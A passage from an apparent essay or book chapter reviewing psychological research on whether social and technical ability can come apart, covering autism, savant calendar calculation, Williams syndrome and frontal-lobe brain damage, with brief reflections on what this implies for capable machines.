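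With data like these, researchers could tell whether the correlation between the two abilities is nearer 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, and whether social ability is a single ability. They could also count lopsided people directly instead of inferring their number from a bell curve. A random sample would have to be enormous for that. Even 24,627 people drawn from the whole population would include only about 33 who were at least three standard deviations above average in technical ability. About five of those 33 would be below average in social ability if the correlation is 0.29, and about one if it is 0.51. Recruiting several thousand outstanding engineers and mathematicians and testing them alongside people from the general population would be more practical.

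## What autistic ability profiles show

Autism is a developmental condition defined by difficulty with social communication and by restricted interests or repetitive behaviour. The best-known examples of people whose technical ability far exceeds their social ability are brilliant autistic mathematicians, physicists and programmers.

Much of the research concerns Asperger syndrome, which clinicians now diagnose as autism. According to *Theories of the autistic mind* (Baron-Cohen, 2008), the diagnosis required a child to have started speaking on time and to have at least an average IQ.

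### Three gifted people and fifteen boys

In a 2001 interview, *Think Different?*, Baron-Cohen recalls three exceptionally able people with Asperger syndrome whom he and his colleagues described in 1999. One was a physics student who had won olympiads in physics and mathematics throughout his teens. Another was a mathematics professor with a Fields Medal, the subject's equivalent of a Nobel Prize. The third was a computer scientist who wrote programs effortlessly. All three had trouble judging what people were thinking or feeling from photographs of their eyes, but could tell from the same photographs whether each person was a man or a woman.

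Difficulty can't explain this pattern, because most people find faces easy and olympiad problems impossible. The mathematician would do better than an ordinary person at mathematics but worse with faces, so by Teuber's reasoning the two must differ in at least two ways. This conclusion is modest, because even Spearman's model gives every test a specific part unrelated to g.

The three cases also depend heavily on the Eyes Test, which measures vocabulary and emotion perception as well as theory of mind. Autistic people do find it harder on average. In *The "Reading the Mind in the Eyes" Test*, Baron-Cohen, Bowen and colleagues (2015) gave it to about 400 autistic men and women and did not find the small advantage that women usually have over men.

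Baron-Cohen, Wheelwright and colleagues, in *Studies of Theory of Mind*, looked for the same pattern in less exceptional people. They tested 15 boys with Asperger syndrome, aged 8 to 14, whose average IQ was 97. The boys answered 20 multiple-choice questions on folk physics (intuitive physics) that their schools had not taught them to solve. They also took a children's version of the Eyes Test, with 28 photographs, as a test of folk psychology (intuitive psychology).

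The boys with Asperger syndrome averaged 16.3 on the physics test, about two standard deviations above pupils aged 12 and 13 at ordinary schools, who averaged 10.6 (boys) and 9.9 (girls). On the Eyes Test they averaged 12.6, no better than children aged 6 to 8 and more than three standard deviations below children aged 10 to 12. They could tell men from women almost perfectly. On a children's version of Raven's Matrices they scored about as expected for their mental age, so unusually high fluid intelligence doesn't explain their lead in physics.

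The two groups were not closely matched. The ordinary pupils were almost a year younger than the boys on average and took no IQ test. None of them took both the physics test and the Eyes Test. The boys attended a special school, and their strong interests included electricity, vehicles and machines, so they may have had more practice. Baron-Cohen and colleagues also accept that the physics scores may reflect close attention to detail rather than a special understanding of how things work.

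Among the 15 boys, scores on the two tests correlated at −0.63, which suggests a trade-off. But with so few boys, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to −0.9. Baron-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a child who understands objects better than people will spend more time with objects and so learn even more about them. If that explains the trade-off, it comes from how children spend their time and need not apply to a machine that can learn about both at once.

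### Empathizing and systemizing

Baron-Cohen later developed folk psychology and folk physics into two broader dimensions. Empathizing means recognising what someone else thinks or feels and wanting to respond with a suitable emotion. Systemizing is the drive to analyse or build anything that follows rules, such as an engine or a timetable.

The largest study of the two, *Testing the Empathizing–Systemizing theory of sex differences* (Greenberg, Warrier and colleagues, 2018), used questionnaires from about 670,000 visitors to a website for a British television documentary about autism. Of these, 36,648 reported an autism diagnosis. Each scale had ten questions and a maximum score of 20. The table gives the average scores.

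| | Non-autistic men | Autistic men | Non-autistic women | Autistic women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathizing | 8.9 | 6.9 | 10.8 | 8.3 |
| Systemizing | 6.7 | 8.1 | 5.5 | 7.1 |

Autistic men scored 0.41 standard deviations lower than other men on empathizing and 0.30 higher on systemizing. For women, the gaps were 0.51 and 0.39. The groups still overlap a great deal. If the scores follow bell curves, about a third of autistic men rate themselves as more empathetic than the average non-autistic man does. Greenberg and colleagues classed 11% of autistic men as extreme systemizers, whose systemizing far exceeded their empathizing, compared with 4% of other men.

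Szakal and Crespi (2026), in *Does the Extreme Male Brain Hypothesis of Autism Apply More to Females*, combined 34 studies and found that autistic and non-autistic people differ more in empathizing than in systemizing.

Among people without a diagnosis, the two scales correlated at −0.21. In a second sample of about 14,000 people, recruited through a music website, the correlation was almost zero (−0.015). Neither result contradicts the positive correlations between tests of social and technical ability, because the questionnaires recorded how people see themselves. Someone can love railway timetables without being good at mathematics. People may also misjudge how well they read others, and Hendel and Brysbaert found that such self-ratings were almost unrelated to scores on emotion tests.

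The results for occupations are mixed. Non-autistic people working in science, technology, engineering or mathematics scored 1.3 points higher than others on systemizing and 1.1 points lower on empathizing. But autistic people were no more likely than anyone else to work in these fields. Employment figures may understate their technical ability, since many autistic people have trouble getting and keeping jobs. Studies of families have found a stronger link with engineering. Baron-Cohen and colleagues cite a survey of 1,000 families in which the fathers and grandfathers of autistic children were more than twice as likely to be engineers as those of children with other disabilities.

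Greenberg and colleagues attribute autistic people's low empathizing scores mainly to difficulty in working out what other people think and feel. They cite experiments in which autistic people's emotional response to others was intact, so low scores do not mean that autistic people don't care about others. People with psychopathy tend to show the reverse pattern, understanding others well without sharing their feelings.

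### How common technical talent is

Most autistic people are not unusually good at mathematics. *Math abilities in autism spectrum disorder* (Tonizzi and Usai, 2023) combined 13 studies and found that 533 autistic people scored about half a standard deviation lower in mathematics than 525 non-autistic people. *Cognitive correlates of math abilities in autism spectrum disorder* (Tonizzi and Usai, 2024) compared 26 autistic students with 52 others who were equally good at matrix puzzles. The autistic students did worse at remembering arithmetic facts, mental calculation, mathematical inference and problem solving. They also had smaller vocabularies, and vocabulary was more closely related to mathematics in their group than in the other.

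A larger meta-analysis, *The Proficiency and Variability of Mathematical Ability*, found that autistic people scored on average 0.18 standard deviations below the published norms for standard mathematics tests and 0.59 below comparison groups. But their scores were about 20% more spread out than the norms and 31% more than those of the comparison groups. A group with a lower average can still have a larger share of people at the very top if its scores are more spread out. If scores follow a bell curve, the differences from the norms imply that about one autistic person in 260 would be at least three standard deviations above the general average, compared with one in 740 people overall. That estimate is uncertain, because real scores may not follow a bell curve so far from the average and the data leave out people who can't take a standard test.

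Autistic people with higher IQs also tend to score higher in mathematics. In the supplement to the same meta-analysis, the correlation was 0.62. Whatever separates social from technical ability in autism doesn't make mathematics independent of other mental skills.

Estimates of technical talent depend on how researchers define it. In *Prevalence of Clinically and Empirically Defined Talents and Strengths in Autism*, Meilleur, Jelenic and Mottron (2014) summarise a survey in which parents of 125 autistic children and young people reported skills that were outstanding for their child's level of functioning. About 15% reported a talent for mathematics or numbers, 9% for spatial tasks, 9% for computing and 3% for mechanical things. Among 254 people at a Montreal clinic, Meilleur and colleagues found that 32% had at some time had a visuospatial talent and 17% a talent for calculation. To count,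 a skill had to be above both the person's own general level and the level expected for their age. This standard includes savant skills but also much milder strengths, and few of these people would be at the level of a leading engineer.

Even autistic people's general ability is hard to summarise in one number. People at the Montreal clinic averaged 0.85 standard deviations below the norm on the Wechsler scales but 0.54 above it on Raven's Matrices. Most, but not all, took both tests. If Raven's is the better measure of g, the Wechsler scales may make some autistic people look less able than they are, because many of the questions are spoken.

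### What diagnosis selects

An autism diagnosis requires social difficulty, so researchers who look for a gap between technical and social ability among gifted autistic people are almost certain to find one.

Suppose 1,000 people in a town of 10,000 are technically gifted. Severe social difficulty affects 50 of them (5%) and 900 of the other 9,000 (10%), so technical and social ability tend to go together in this town. Clinicians diagnose autism in half of the people with social difficulty, 25 of whom are gifted and 450 of whom are not. A researcher who tests the 25 gifted autistic people will find that all of them are strong technically and weak socially. If only 1% of the gifted had social difficulty, the researcher would have five people to test and would still find this gap in all of them.

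Studying gifted autistic people in this town shows that some people are both autistic and gifted, but not how many, or whether the two occur together more often than chance would predict. Of the town's 475 autistic people, 5% are gifted, half the rate in the town as a whole.

Finding three striking cases would not be surprising even if autism had no special link with technical ability. If social and technical ability correlate at 0.29, about one in 40 people three standard deviations above average in technical ability is more than one standard deviation below average socially. A country with 50 million adults has about 68,000 people at that technical level or higher, so well over a thousand of them would be that weak socially.

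How clinics and surveys select people can also affect the results. *Abilities and Disabilities* reports that 40% of 440 autistic people at specialised German clinics had an IQ above 115, compared with about 16% of the population. *Prevalence of Autism Spectrum Disorder Among Children Aged 8 Years*, which uses American health surveillance data from 2014, reports that only 44% of 3,714 autistic children had an IQ above 85, compared with about 84% of all children. Who counts as autistic has also changed. *Autism Spectrum Disorder and IQ* describes studies from 1966 to 2001 in which typically 70% of autistic people had an IQ below 70, while a more recent study put the share at 31%. A researcher could therefore find quite different typical profiles depending on the decade and the clinic. Greenberg and colleagues' volunteers were unusual too, since more than 5% of them were autistic, about five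 times the share in the population.

Some of the evidence is harder to explain by selection. A diagnosis of Asperger syndrome made the 15 boys likely to score low on the Eyes Test, but it didn't require them to score two standard deviations above other children in physics. Their intense interests, which are also part of the diagnosis, may explain some of that lead. Selection also can't explain away the mathematician with the Fields Medal, who shows that a person can reach the highest level of abstract reasoning and still be below average at reading faces.

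### False beliefs and verbal ability

For many years Baron-Cohen and others attributed the social difficulties of autism to an impaired theory of mind. Their evidence began in 1985 with the false-belief task about Sally's ball, which most of the autistic children failed, as Baron-Cohen (1997) recalls in *Are Children with Autism Superior at Folk Physics?*.

The problem seemed specific to minds, because autistic children did much better on a similar task about a camera. In two studies that Baron-Cohen and colleagues describe, a child photographed an object with a Polaroid camera, and the experimenter moved the object while the picture developed. Autistic children could say where the object would be in the photograph, even though they could see it somewhere else. They could therefore distinguish an outdated picture of the world from its current state. The two tasks are not perfectly matched,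 though, because the photograph accurately records the past, whereas Sally has a mistaken belief about the present.

Many autistic people pass false-belief tasks, and verbal ability is closely related to who passes. The psychologist Francesca Happé reported in 1995 that autistic children had an even chance of passing when their vocabulary matched that of a typical child of about nine, whereas non-autistic children had the same chance with the vocabulary of a four-year-old. Autistic children therefore seemed to need far more language to pass.

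One explanation is that language lets a child reason out the answer like a logic puzzle. A child who can put into words that Sally thinks the ball is still in the first place can infer where she will look. But understanding what other people think may also help children learn language, because they learn many words by working out what the speaker means. Or children with little language may fail because they misunderstand the question.

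Passing may also depend on general mental control, because the child has to set aside the ball's real location. Hemmers, Baethge and colleagues (2022), in *Are Executive Dysfunctions Relevant for the Autism-Specific Cognitive Profile?*, combined 42 studies of 1,546 autistic and 1,206 non-autistic people. The autistic groups did worse on average both at theory of mind and at executive functions, such as planning, inhibition and working memory. But across studies the two differences were not significantly related, as they should have been if weak mental control caused the trouble with theory of mind. This is limited evidence against that explanation, because a relation between two abilities within individuals may not appear in group averages.

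Gernsbacher and Yergeau argued in 2019 that the evidence does not support the claim that autistic people lack a theory of mind. They pointed out that many autistic people pass the tests, that some groups without autism often fail them, and that some of the best-known findings have failed to replicate. They also noted that different tests agree poorly with one another and predict little about everyday behavior. These are strong objections to the idea that autistic people cannot understand minds. They don't rule out an average difference, like the one Hemmers and colleagues found, but they make it harder to say what that difference is.

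### Compensation

Some autistic people manage social life well by learning explicitly what others seem to pick up without trying. Psychologists call this compensation. They may prepare questions and jokes in advance, copy a colleague's gestures, follow a rule about how long to hold eye contact, or use logic to work out what someone is likely to be thinking. Compensation overlaps with camouflaging, which *Autistic Traits and Camouflaging* (2026) describes as changing one's behaviour to appear non-autistic.

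In a 2019 study, the psychologist Lucy Livingston and her colleagues compared two groups of autistic adolescents who did equally poorly on a test of theory of mind. Only one group showed good social skills when a clinician observed them. That group had higher IQs and better executive functions, as one would expect if they used general ability to compensate for weak social intuition. They also reported more anxiety.

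When Livingston and her colleagues asked adults about their compensation strategies, many said that using them was exhausting. Simple rules and scripts often failed in unfamiliar situations or when the person was tired or under stress. When the strategies worked, other people saw no sign of difficulty, which could delay a diagnosis and leave the person without help.

Diagnostic manuals now describe this pattern. Tonizzi and Usai explain that, according to the World Health Organization's current manual, some autistic people may show no evident social difficulty in childhood because they make an exceptional effort to adapt. Their difficulties may become obvious only in adolescence or adulthood, when social life demands more than they can manage. Others improve as they get older. Peking University's *PKU Research Reveals Hierarchical Structure of Social Functioning Differences in Autism* (2026)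 describes a large meta-analysis suggesting that differences in some social skills could widen with age, but that experience and compensatory strategies could help people improve.

The link with IQ doesn't prove that reasoning produced the good social skills. The socially skilled adolescents may have had milder difficulties that the theory of mind test failed to detect. Since both groups did equally poorly on that test, the skilled group had learned how to behave, but perhaps not how to read people. Someone who has learned to ask after a colleague's family will seem considerate even if they can't tell that the colleague is upset.

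### Misunderstanding in both directions

In 2012 the British sociologist Damian Milton, who is autistic, argued that autistic and non-autistic people have trouble understanding each other because they experience the world differently. He called this the double empathy problem. He argued that psychologists had blamed it on autistic people alone, and that the non-autistic way of communicating counts as normal because non-autistic people are the majority.

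Evidence suggests that autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand each other. Crompton, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people*, cite studies in which non-autistic people struggled to identify autistic people's facial expressions and thoughts, and work showing that each group predicts the movements of its own members more accurately. An autistic person's low score on the Eyes Test may therefore come partly from unfamiliarity with how non-autistic people show their feelings. The test's answers were also set by agreement, so a minority who read faces differently will lose points.

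In 2020, Crompton and her colleagues tested one consequence of Milton's idea by having people pass a story along chains of eight, each person retelling it to the next. Some chains were entirely autistic, some were entirely non-autistic, and some alternated between the two. The autistic chains passed on as many details as the non-autistic ones, but the mixed chains lost significantly more. People also felt more at ease with members of their own group. The result attracted a lot of attention, although the study had only 72 participants, in nine chains.

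In 2025 Crompton and colleagues repeated the experiment with 311 people in Edinburgh, Nottingham and Dallas, this time in chains of six, having published their predictions and methods in advance. Each chain passed on a fictional story and a factual passage, and the mixed chains did no worse than the others on either. For the factual passage, the data were 125 times more likely if the type of chain made no difference than if it did. For the story, they were about eight times more likely. Autistic chains lost details of the story slightly faster than non-autistic ones, which the researchers had not predicted, but there was no such difference for the factual passage. The earlier finding about ease also failed to replicate, because non-autistic chains reported the best rapport.

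A companion experiment had the same result with a task that involved less talking. Wilks, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Visuospatial information transfer and task self-assessment*, had 310 adults show one another how to fold a 24-piece puzzle toy into the shape of a dog. Autistic, non-autistic and mixed chains placed about the same number of pieces correctly.

The larger studies count against both the claim that communication breaks down specifically when autistic and non-autistic people talk to each other and the idea that autistic people are generally bad at passing on information. But the participants were not typical of autistic people. Their average IQ was 116, and about a quarter had diagnosed themselves. The tasks also mostly required memory and clear explanation, and a person can retell a story accurately without guessing what the listener thinks of it. Milton's broader point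 doesn't depend on these results, and the studies of facial expressions still support it.

### Reasoning in place of intuition

General reasoning seems able to replace social intuition for some problems, especially when there is time to think and the facts are stated in words. For example, many autistic people pass the false-belief task once they have enough language. Reasoning works less well in live conversation, where people usually reply within a fraction of a second and much of the information is in faces and tone of voice. Compensating through reasoning can still produce good social behaviour in conversation, but it is tiring and sometimes fails.

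People who can reason their way to the right answer when asked may not reach it unprompted. In 2009 Atsushi Senju and colleagues reported that adults with Asperger syndrome could pass spoken false-belief tasks but, unlike other adults, did not look ahead to where a misinformed character would search. Later researchers have had trouble getting even non-autistic adults to look ahead reliably, so this experiment alone can't settle the matter.

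A machine that reasoned deliberately about people would not get tired or anxious, and it might be fast enough to keep up with a conversation. The difficulties humans have with compensation are therefore a poor reason to think that a capable machine would stay bad with people. A better reason is that it might lack information. Autistic people who compensate have spent their lives among others, noticing what went wrong and adjusting their rules. A machine that had learned only about bridges and circuits would have no such experience. It would also differ from every human far more than autistic and non-autistic people differ from each other, so it couldn't safely predict people by working out what it would do in their place.

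Nobody knows how far reasoning could go without any social intuition, because no autistic person lacks it entirely. Autistic people vary in how much they have, and even someone who finds faces baffling has felt hunger, fear and friendship, like the people they are trying to understand.

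## What savant skills and Williams syndrome show

The gifted autistic people in Baron-Cohen's studies had at least average general ability, so it is hard to tell how much their technical success depended on it. Savants are a better test, because many have a considerable intellectual disability and a skill far above their general level. *Identical Twin-"Idiot Savants"* (Horwitz, 1965), whose title uses the clinical term of the time, described twins who could not add up to 30. Yet when told a date of birth, they could correctly say that the next birthday was 30 weeks away.

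### How common savant skills are

Estimates of how many autistic people have savant skills depend on what counts as a savant skill and who judges it. Kennedy and Squire, in *An analysis of calendar performance in two autistic calendar savants*, say that about 10% of autistic people have "striking islands of ability". In 2009 the psychologist Patricia Howlin and her colleagues counted a skill only if it was clearly above both the person's general level and that of other people of the same age. Meilleur and colleagues, summarising that study, report that parents described such a skill in 26% of 93 autistic adults, and that 28.5% of the full sample of 137 people had either such a skill or an exceptional score on part of a Wechsler test. Hughes, Ward and colleagues (2018), in *Savant syndrome has a distinct psychological profile in autism*, quote a figure of up to 37% from the same study.

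Looser definitions give higher figures. In the survey of 125 autistic children and young people, parents reported that 42% had at least one skill that was outstanding for the child's own level. Simply Psychology's *Identification Of Exceptional Skills In Autistic Children* describes a 2023 study in which parents reported an exceptional skill in 53% of the children, teachers in 21% and a clinical psychologist in 29%. Parents may be too generous, but a teacher may never find out that a pupil can calculate dates. *Exploring the familial role of social responsiveness differences* cites studies in which parents' reports were a good guide to children's talents.

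### How to work out a weekday

The best-studied savant skill is calendar calculation, or naming the day of the week for a past or future date. Several regularities in the calendar make this easier than it looks.

- Weekdays repeat every seven days, so the 1st, 8th, 15th, 22nd and 29th of a month all fall on the same weekday.
- Some months match. In a year without a leap day, 1 March and 1 November are 245 days apart, which is exactly 35 weeks, so they fall on the same weekday. February matches them too. January matches October, April matches July, and September matches December.
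- An ordinary year is 52 weeks and one day long, so a date moves on by one weekday each year, or by two if there is a 29 February in between. 1 March was a Friday in 2013, a Saturday in 2014, a Sunday in 2015 and a Tuesday in 2016.
- In 28 years a date moves on by 28 weekdays, plus seven for the leap days. That makes 35, or five full weeks, so the calendar repeats. Years such as 1900, which break the usual pattern of leap years, interrupt this cycle, but everything repeats after 400 years.

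There are only 14 different yearly calendars, because 1 January can fall on any of seven weekdays and the year can be either a leap year or an ordinary one.

Suppose someone remembers that 1 March 1998 was a Sunday and wants to know what day 19 November 1970 was. Since 1970 is 28 years before 1998, 1 March 1970 was also a Sunday. November always starts on the same weekday as March, so 1 November 1970 was a Sunday, and so was 15 November. The 19th was four days later, a Thursday.

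### Rules or memory

Savants who do calendar calculations might use regularities in the calendar, or they might simply remember many dates. Hermelin and O'Connor (1986), in *Idiot savant calendrical calculators*, tested this in three experiments. Every savant used at least some of the rules based on these regularities, and the more able ones used all three rules tested.

The order of questions can reveal whether savants use a rule to name weekdays. Hughes and colleagues explain that savants name the weekday for 1 November faster just after a question about 1 March, which has the same answer, than after one about 1 September. Matching months should not help someone who recalls each date separately, although repeating an answer may save a little time anyway.

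Heavey, Hermelin and colleagues (2012) tested memory instead of speed in *The structure of savant calendrical knowledge*. They showed eight savants lists of dates, told them not to calculate, and a minute later asked them to recall as many as they could. The savants recalled an average of 5.9 of eight dates when all the dates fell on the same weekday and 3.9 when they didn't. Seven of them also recalled an average of 6.3 of eight dates spaced 28 years apart, but only about four when the gaps were 11 or 17 years. The savants showed no such advantage for a list of Easter Sundays until the researchers told them what the dates were. The date of Easter depends on the moon, so knowing the structure of the calendar doesn't help identify it.

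Most of the eight savants could not say what linked the dates or how they calculated. Heavey and colleagues compare this to grammar, which people use correctly without being able to state the rules. They think savants absorb many individual pairs of dates and weekdays and, with practice, pick up the regularities even if they aren't looking for them. This account fits an earlier neural network model of calendar calculation.

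Other savants seem to rely mainly on memory. Kennedy and Squire tested two, DG and RN, on more than 1,300 dates each. DG, a boy of 9 or 10, was right 82% of the time for 1993 to 1998. RN, a man in his thirties, was right 78% of the time for 1971 to 1999. Both did much worse outside a limited range of years, which shouldn't have happened if they were using the 28-year cycle. Kennedy and Squire suggest that DG and RN had memorised the 14 possible yearly calendars.

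But DG and RN used what they had memorised very differently. DG looked for one second at a single month from an unknown year, then correctly answered 94% of questions about other dates in that year. RN looked for 10 to 30 seconds and answered 35% correctly, when guessing would give about 14%. DG later lost interest in calendars and began memorising American highway maps.

### Practice and IQ

Practice matters. A report in Tes, a British education magazine, describes two boys aged five and six who deliberately learned calendars. They took more than ten seconds to answer questions about dates and covered less than ten years, but they had already noticed some regularities. A mathematics professor matched the best adult savants on the same kinds of test, with dates as far ahead as the year 820,000. He struggled only when he had to name years in which, for example, 1 March falls on a Wednesday.

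The evidence on whether calendar skill rises with IQ is mixed. Kennedy and Squire cite a 1984 study that found no relation between the two. *Calendrical calculation and intelligence* reports that accuracy and knowledge of the calendar's regularities rose with IQ among ten savants whose IQs ranged from 50 to 97. Heavey and colleagues' eight savants all answered every trial of a short test correctly. The fastest took 1.7 seconds per date and scored 76 on Raven's Matrices, where the average is 100, while the slowest took 6.4 seconds and scored 108. One savant, who scored 102, could cover 25,000 years, but none of the others had a range of more than 260 years.

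These patterns come from so few people that none is secure. They suggest that general ability has more to do with how far the skill extends than with whether someone can acquire it. General ability may also help with other kinds of savant skill. *Defining the clinical and cognitive phenotype of child savants* (2017) reports that autistic children with savant skills had better working memory and analytic skills than autistic children without them.

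The skill doesn't require poor social ability either. *Effective Connectivity Reveals Strategy Differences in an Expert Calculator* describes YV, a man with postgraduate training in mathematics and computer science who can name the weekdays for up to 93 dates in a minute. He is outgoing, his score on a questionnaire was well below the level associated with autism, and he can explain his method.

Hughes and colleagues compared autistic adults with and without savant skills and found no difference in how they rated their own social and communication skills. Their analysis favoured there being no difference over the study being too small to detect one. The savants did report more interest in systems and technical matters, more sensitivity to sights and sounds, and more worry about getting things just right. One theory holds that savants have more time to practise because they take less interest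 in other people, which predicts that they should have weaker social skills than other autistic people. The study is only modest evidence against such a trade-off between social and savant skills, because all its data are self-reported, including whether someone was a savant.

### From calendars to engineering

Savant skills are usually in memory, music, art, arithmetic or calendar calculation. Hughes and colleagues' first experiment included 44 savants, many of whom reported several skills. Twenty-six had exceptional memory, 16 were skilled in mathematics and 16 in art. Twelve had absolute pitch, and 12 were fluent in several languages. Nine could reproduce music, eight could build mechanical things, six played an instrument and three were calendar calculators. Twenty-five ticked "other".

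None of these categories is research or the design of something new that has to work. Mechanical building comes closest, but the participants were autistic adults with enough general ability to complete a set of online questionnaires, so they don't show that someone can become an engineer without that much general ability. Art can be open-ended too, but an artist can draw a bridge without working out how to make it carry traffic.

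Some researchers think savants do more than reproduce what they have seen. *In Prototypical Autism, the Genetic Ability to Learn Language Is Triggered by Structured Information* describes "creative mastery" of the laws of a domain, and notes that calendar savants can work from a date to its weekday or from a weekday to a list of years. Their skill is flexible, but it applies to a system whose rules never change. Engineers have to decide which rules apply and what to do when the client's wishes conflict. Savants show that a person can reach a very high level in a closed domain without high general ability, but they provide no example of someone doing an engineer's whole job without it.

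### Williams syndrome

People with Williams syndrome are missing 25 to 28 genes from one copy of chromosome 7. The condition affects between one person in 7,500 and one in 20,000. *Logic and felicity in the face of intellectual disability* gives an average IQ of about 60, with a range from 20 to 106. Many people with the syndrome eagerly approach others, including strangers, and show great empathy. They tend to have much more trouble with spatial tasks, such as copying a pattern with blocks, than with talking.

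Williams syndrome looks like the reverse of the autistic mathematician's case. In 1985 Ursula Bellugi, who studied language and the brain at the Salk Institute, began studying a 14-year-old girl called Crystal. *Early Communicative Development in Williams Syndrome* (Diez-Itza, Llona and Martínez, 2023) recounts how the researchers compared Crystal and two other adolescents with Williams syndrome with adolescents who had Down syndrome. They concluded that the three with Williams syndrome had intact language, although they reasoned like young children and their drawings had little structure. According to *Space and language in Williams syndrome* (Landau and Ferrara, 2013), such cases suggested that a small group of genes could affect one mental system and spare the others.

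### Towers and playmates

In *Dissociating intuitive physics from intuitive psychology*, Kamps, Julian and colleagues (2017) tested the contrast directly in 16 adults with Williams syndrome. They matched each adult with a child, usually eight or nine years old, who had similar raw scores on a short intelligence test. They also tested 16 four-year-olds.

In the physics task, participants watched 54 six-second videos of unstable towers of blocks and judged whether each tower would fall towards the red or the green side. In the psychology task, they watched 28 videos of a child playing with Lego and judged whether the child was alone or playing with a friend just out of view. Guessing would give 50% correct on either task. The table shows the approximate percentage of correct answers, calculated from the differences between groups and tasks that Kamps and colleagues report.

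| Group | Towers | Playmates |
|---|---|---|
| Adults with Williams syndrome | 58 | 75 |
| Matched children | 80 | 73 |
| Four-year-olds | 59 | 57 |

The adults with Williams syndrome did as well as the matched children on the playmates but no better than four-year-olds on the towers. Fourteen of the 16 adults did worse on the towers than on the playmates, while 12 of the 16 matched children did better on the towers. The contrast remained when the researchers left out the five adults who scored at or below chance on the towers, so a few people misunderstanding the task doesn't explain it.

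Poor spatial skill might explain why people with Williams syndrome have trouble predicting how a tower will fall. Kamps and colleagues reply that people with the syndrome do as well as matched children on many tests of seeing how things are arranged, and that predicting a fall also requires a sense of weight and force. Mitko and Fischer found that spatial tests explained only part of the differences in ordinary adults' tower scores. But even if the task depends only modestly on spatial skill, having very little of it could still lower a person's score a great deal.

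Kamps and colleagues say that this result and the evidence from autism together form "an effective double dissociation". The result counts against the idea that social tasks are simply harder versions of physical ones, because these adults found the physical task harder. But Teuber's argument requires each group to outscore the other on one of the same two tests, and the autistic boys who did so well on Baron-Cohen's physics questions never took these tests. The social test is also undemanding, because participants had to notice from someone's movements that they had company, not work out what they believed. The adults' social ability counts as "spared" here because they did as well as eight-year-olds.

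The brain in Williams syndrome has also developed differently from the start, and Martínez-Castilla and Sotillo (2014), in *Pitch Processing in Children with Williams Syndrome*, describe the objection that it therefore can't show how an ordinary brain is organised. Kamps and colleagues found that the adults and the matched children succeeded in similar patterns across easy, medium and hard towers, which suggests that they approached the task in the same way. But with groups of 16, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

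### Friendliness and understanding

Later studies contradicted the claim that language is intact in Williams syndrome. They found problems with speech sounds, grammar, vocabulary and above all conversation, where people with the syndrome may drift off the point or misunderstand what others say. Language was a relative strength for the 14 children in Martínez-Castilla and Sotillo's study, but still far below average, with a mean verbal IQ of 62 compared with a mean full IQ of 49.

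Some early studies found that people with Williams syndrome were good at understanding other people's minds. In one, half of the group did about as well as ordinary adults at reading complex feelings from photographs of eyes. Later results were often worse. Hirai, Muramatsu and colleagues (2013), in *Developmental changes in mental rotation ability and visual perspective-taking in children*, gave two false-belief tasks to 26 people with Williams syndrome, whose average age was 16, and to 26 children of about eight with similar vocabularies. On a task like the one about Sally's ball, 13 of the people with Williams syndrome passed, compared with 21 of the children. On a task about what someone would expect to find in a container, 9 passed, compared with 22.

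Hirai and colleagues also covered a toy, placed a doll at another side of the table and asked which view of the toy the doll would see. The people with Williams syndrome did badly, and those with larger vocabularies did no better. The task requires spatial skill as well as an interest in the doll's point of view. Spatial weakness may not fully explain the result, though, because their ability to picture the toy itself turning did improve with vocabulary.

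Signs of social difficulty appear early. Diez-Itza and colleagues cite a study in which 34% of young children with Williams syndrome could not use an adult's gaze to find a distant object. In another, preschoolers with the syndrome were worse than children with Down syndrome at understanding what someone meant by pointing or looking, despite having higher IQs. Recent work has found similarities between Williams syndrome and autism in social interaction, though people once described the two conditions as opposites.

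Williams syndrome therefore shows that an interest in people is separate from skill at reading them. Someone with the syndrome can seek out company, notice that a face looks sad and respond warmly, yet fail to work out that another person has been misled. A machine's manner, whether friendly or indifferent, would likewise be poor evidence of how well it understands people. The syndrome also doesn't provide an opposite to the mathematician with the Fields Medal, someone with outstanding social ability and very little technical ability.

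### What carries over to a capable machine

A machine that could do an engineer's whole job would have high general ability, or something equivalent. Most savants and people with Williams syndrome lack this, so they are less able to reason their way around a weakness, the way some autistic people with higher IQs seem to in social life. For example, an adult with Williams syndrome who can't see which way a tower will fall is unlikely to calculate the answer instead, as a machine might. The gaps between abilities in these groups may therefore be wider than any we should expect in such a machine.

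The savants are better evidence of what learning from examples can achieve. Heavey and colleagues' participants became experts through exposure to one kind of material, without high general ability and mostly without being able to state a rule. A machine could learn how people usually behave from a vast number of conversations, and predict them well in familiar situations without being good at engineering. This would be harder than learning the calendar, because the calendar has only 14 patterns and people can change their behaviour when someone tries to predict it.

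## What brain damage shows

One objection to the evidence from Williams syndrome is that the brain has developed differently from the start. This objection does not apply to adults whose brains are damaged by a tumour, stroke or bullet, because their brains developed normally and they had spent decades dealing with both people and things.

### A clever man whose life fell apart

In 1985 Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described a patient they called EVR. According to *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?*, he had been a happily married father of two and a leader in his community. When he was 35, surgeons removed a brain tumour, and he was left with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex on both sides of the brain. This region is the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, above the eyes.

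Schneider and Koenigs (2017), in *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, report that EVR then became so unreliable and disorganised that he could not keep a job. He started an unwise business and went bankrupt. His long marriage ended, he soon began a short-lived relationship with a disreputable partner, and he eventually had to move in with his parents. Yet he scored normally or better on nearly all the standard tests of language, intelligence, attention and mental control.

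EVR's case may be weaker evidence that social skill is separate from intelligence than it first appears. His intelligence was intact and his dealings with people had broken down, but he did at least as well as healthy people when Jeffrey Saver and Damasio tested his social knowledge in 1991. They asked him to think of ways out of awkward social situations, foresee the consequences of actions, plan how to reach a social goal and reason about moral dilemmas.

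So EVR could still work out how people would behave, at least when someone asked him to. He had lost the ability to run his life sensibly, which these tests don't measure. Eddy's complaint that most social tests prompt people to think about others' minds applies especially to him.

His difficulties may not have been specifically social either. Schneider and Koenigs describe a gambling task in which people choose cards from four decks, two of which pay well at first but lose money in the long run. Healthy people learn to avoid the bad decks, but patients with ventromedial damage keep choosing them. Such patients also do badly at financial planning and at searching for an apartment. In a 2017 experiment, patients with this damage had trouble thinking of workable responses both to social problems, such as an angry friend at a party, and to supposedly nonsocial ones, such as being unable to pay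 a restaurant bill.

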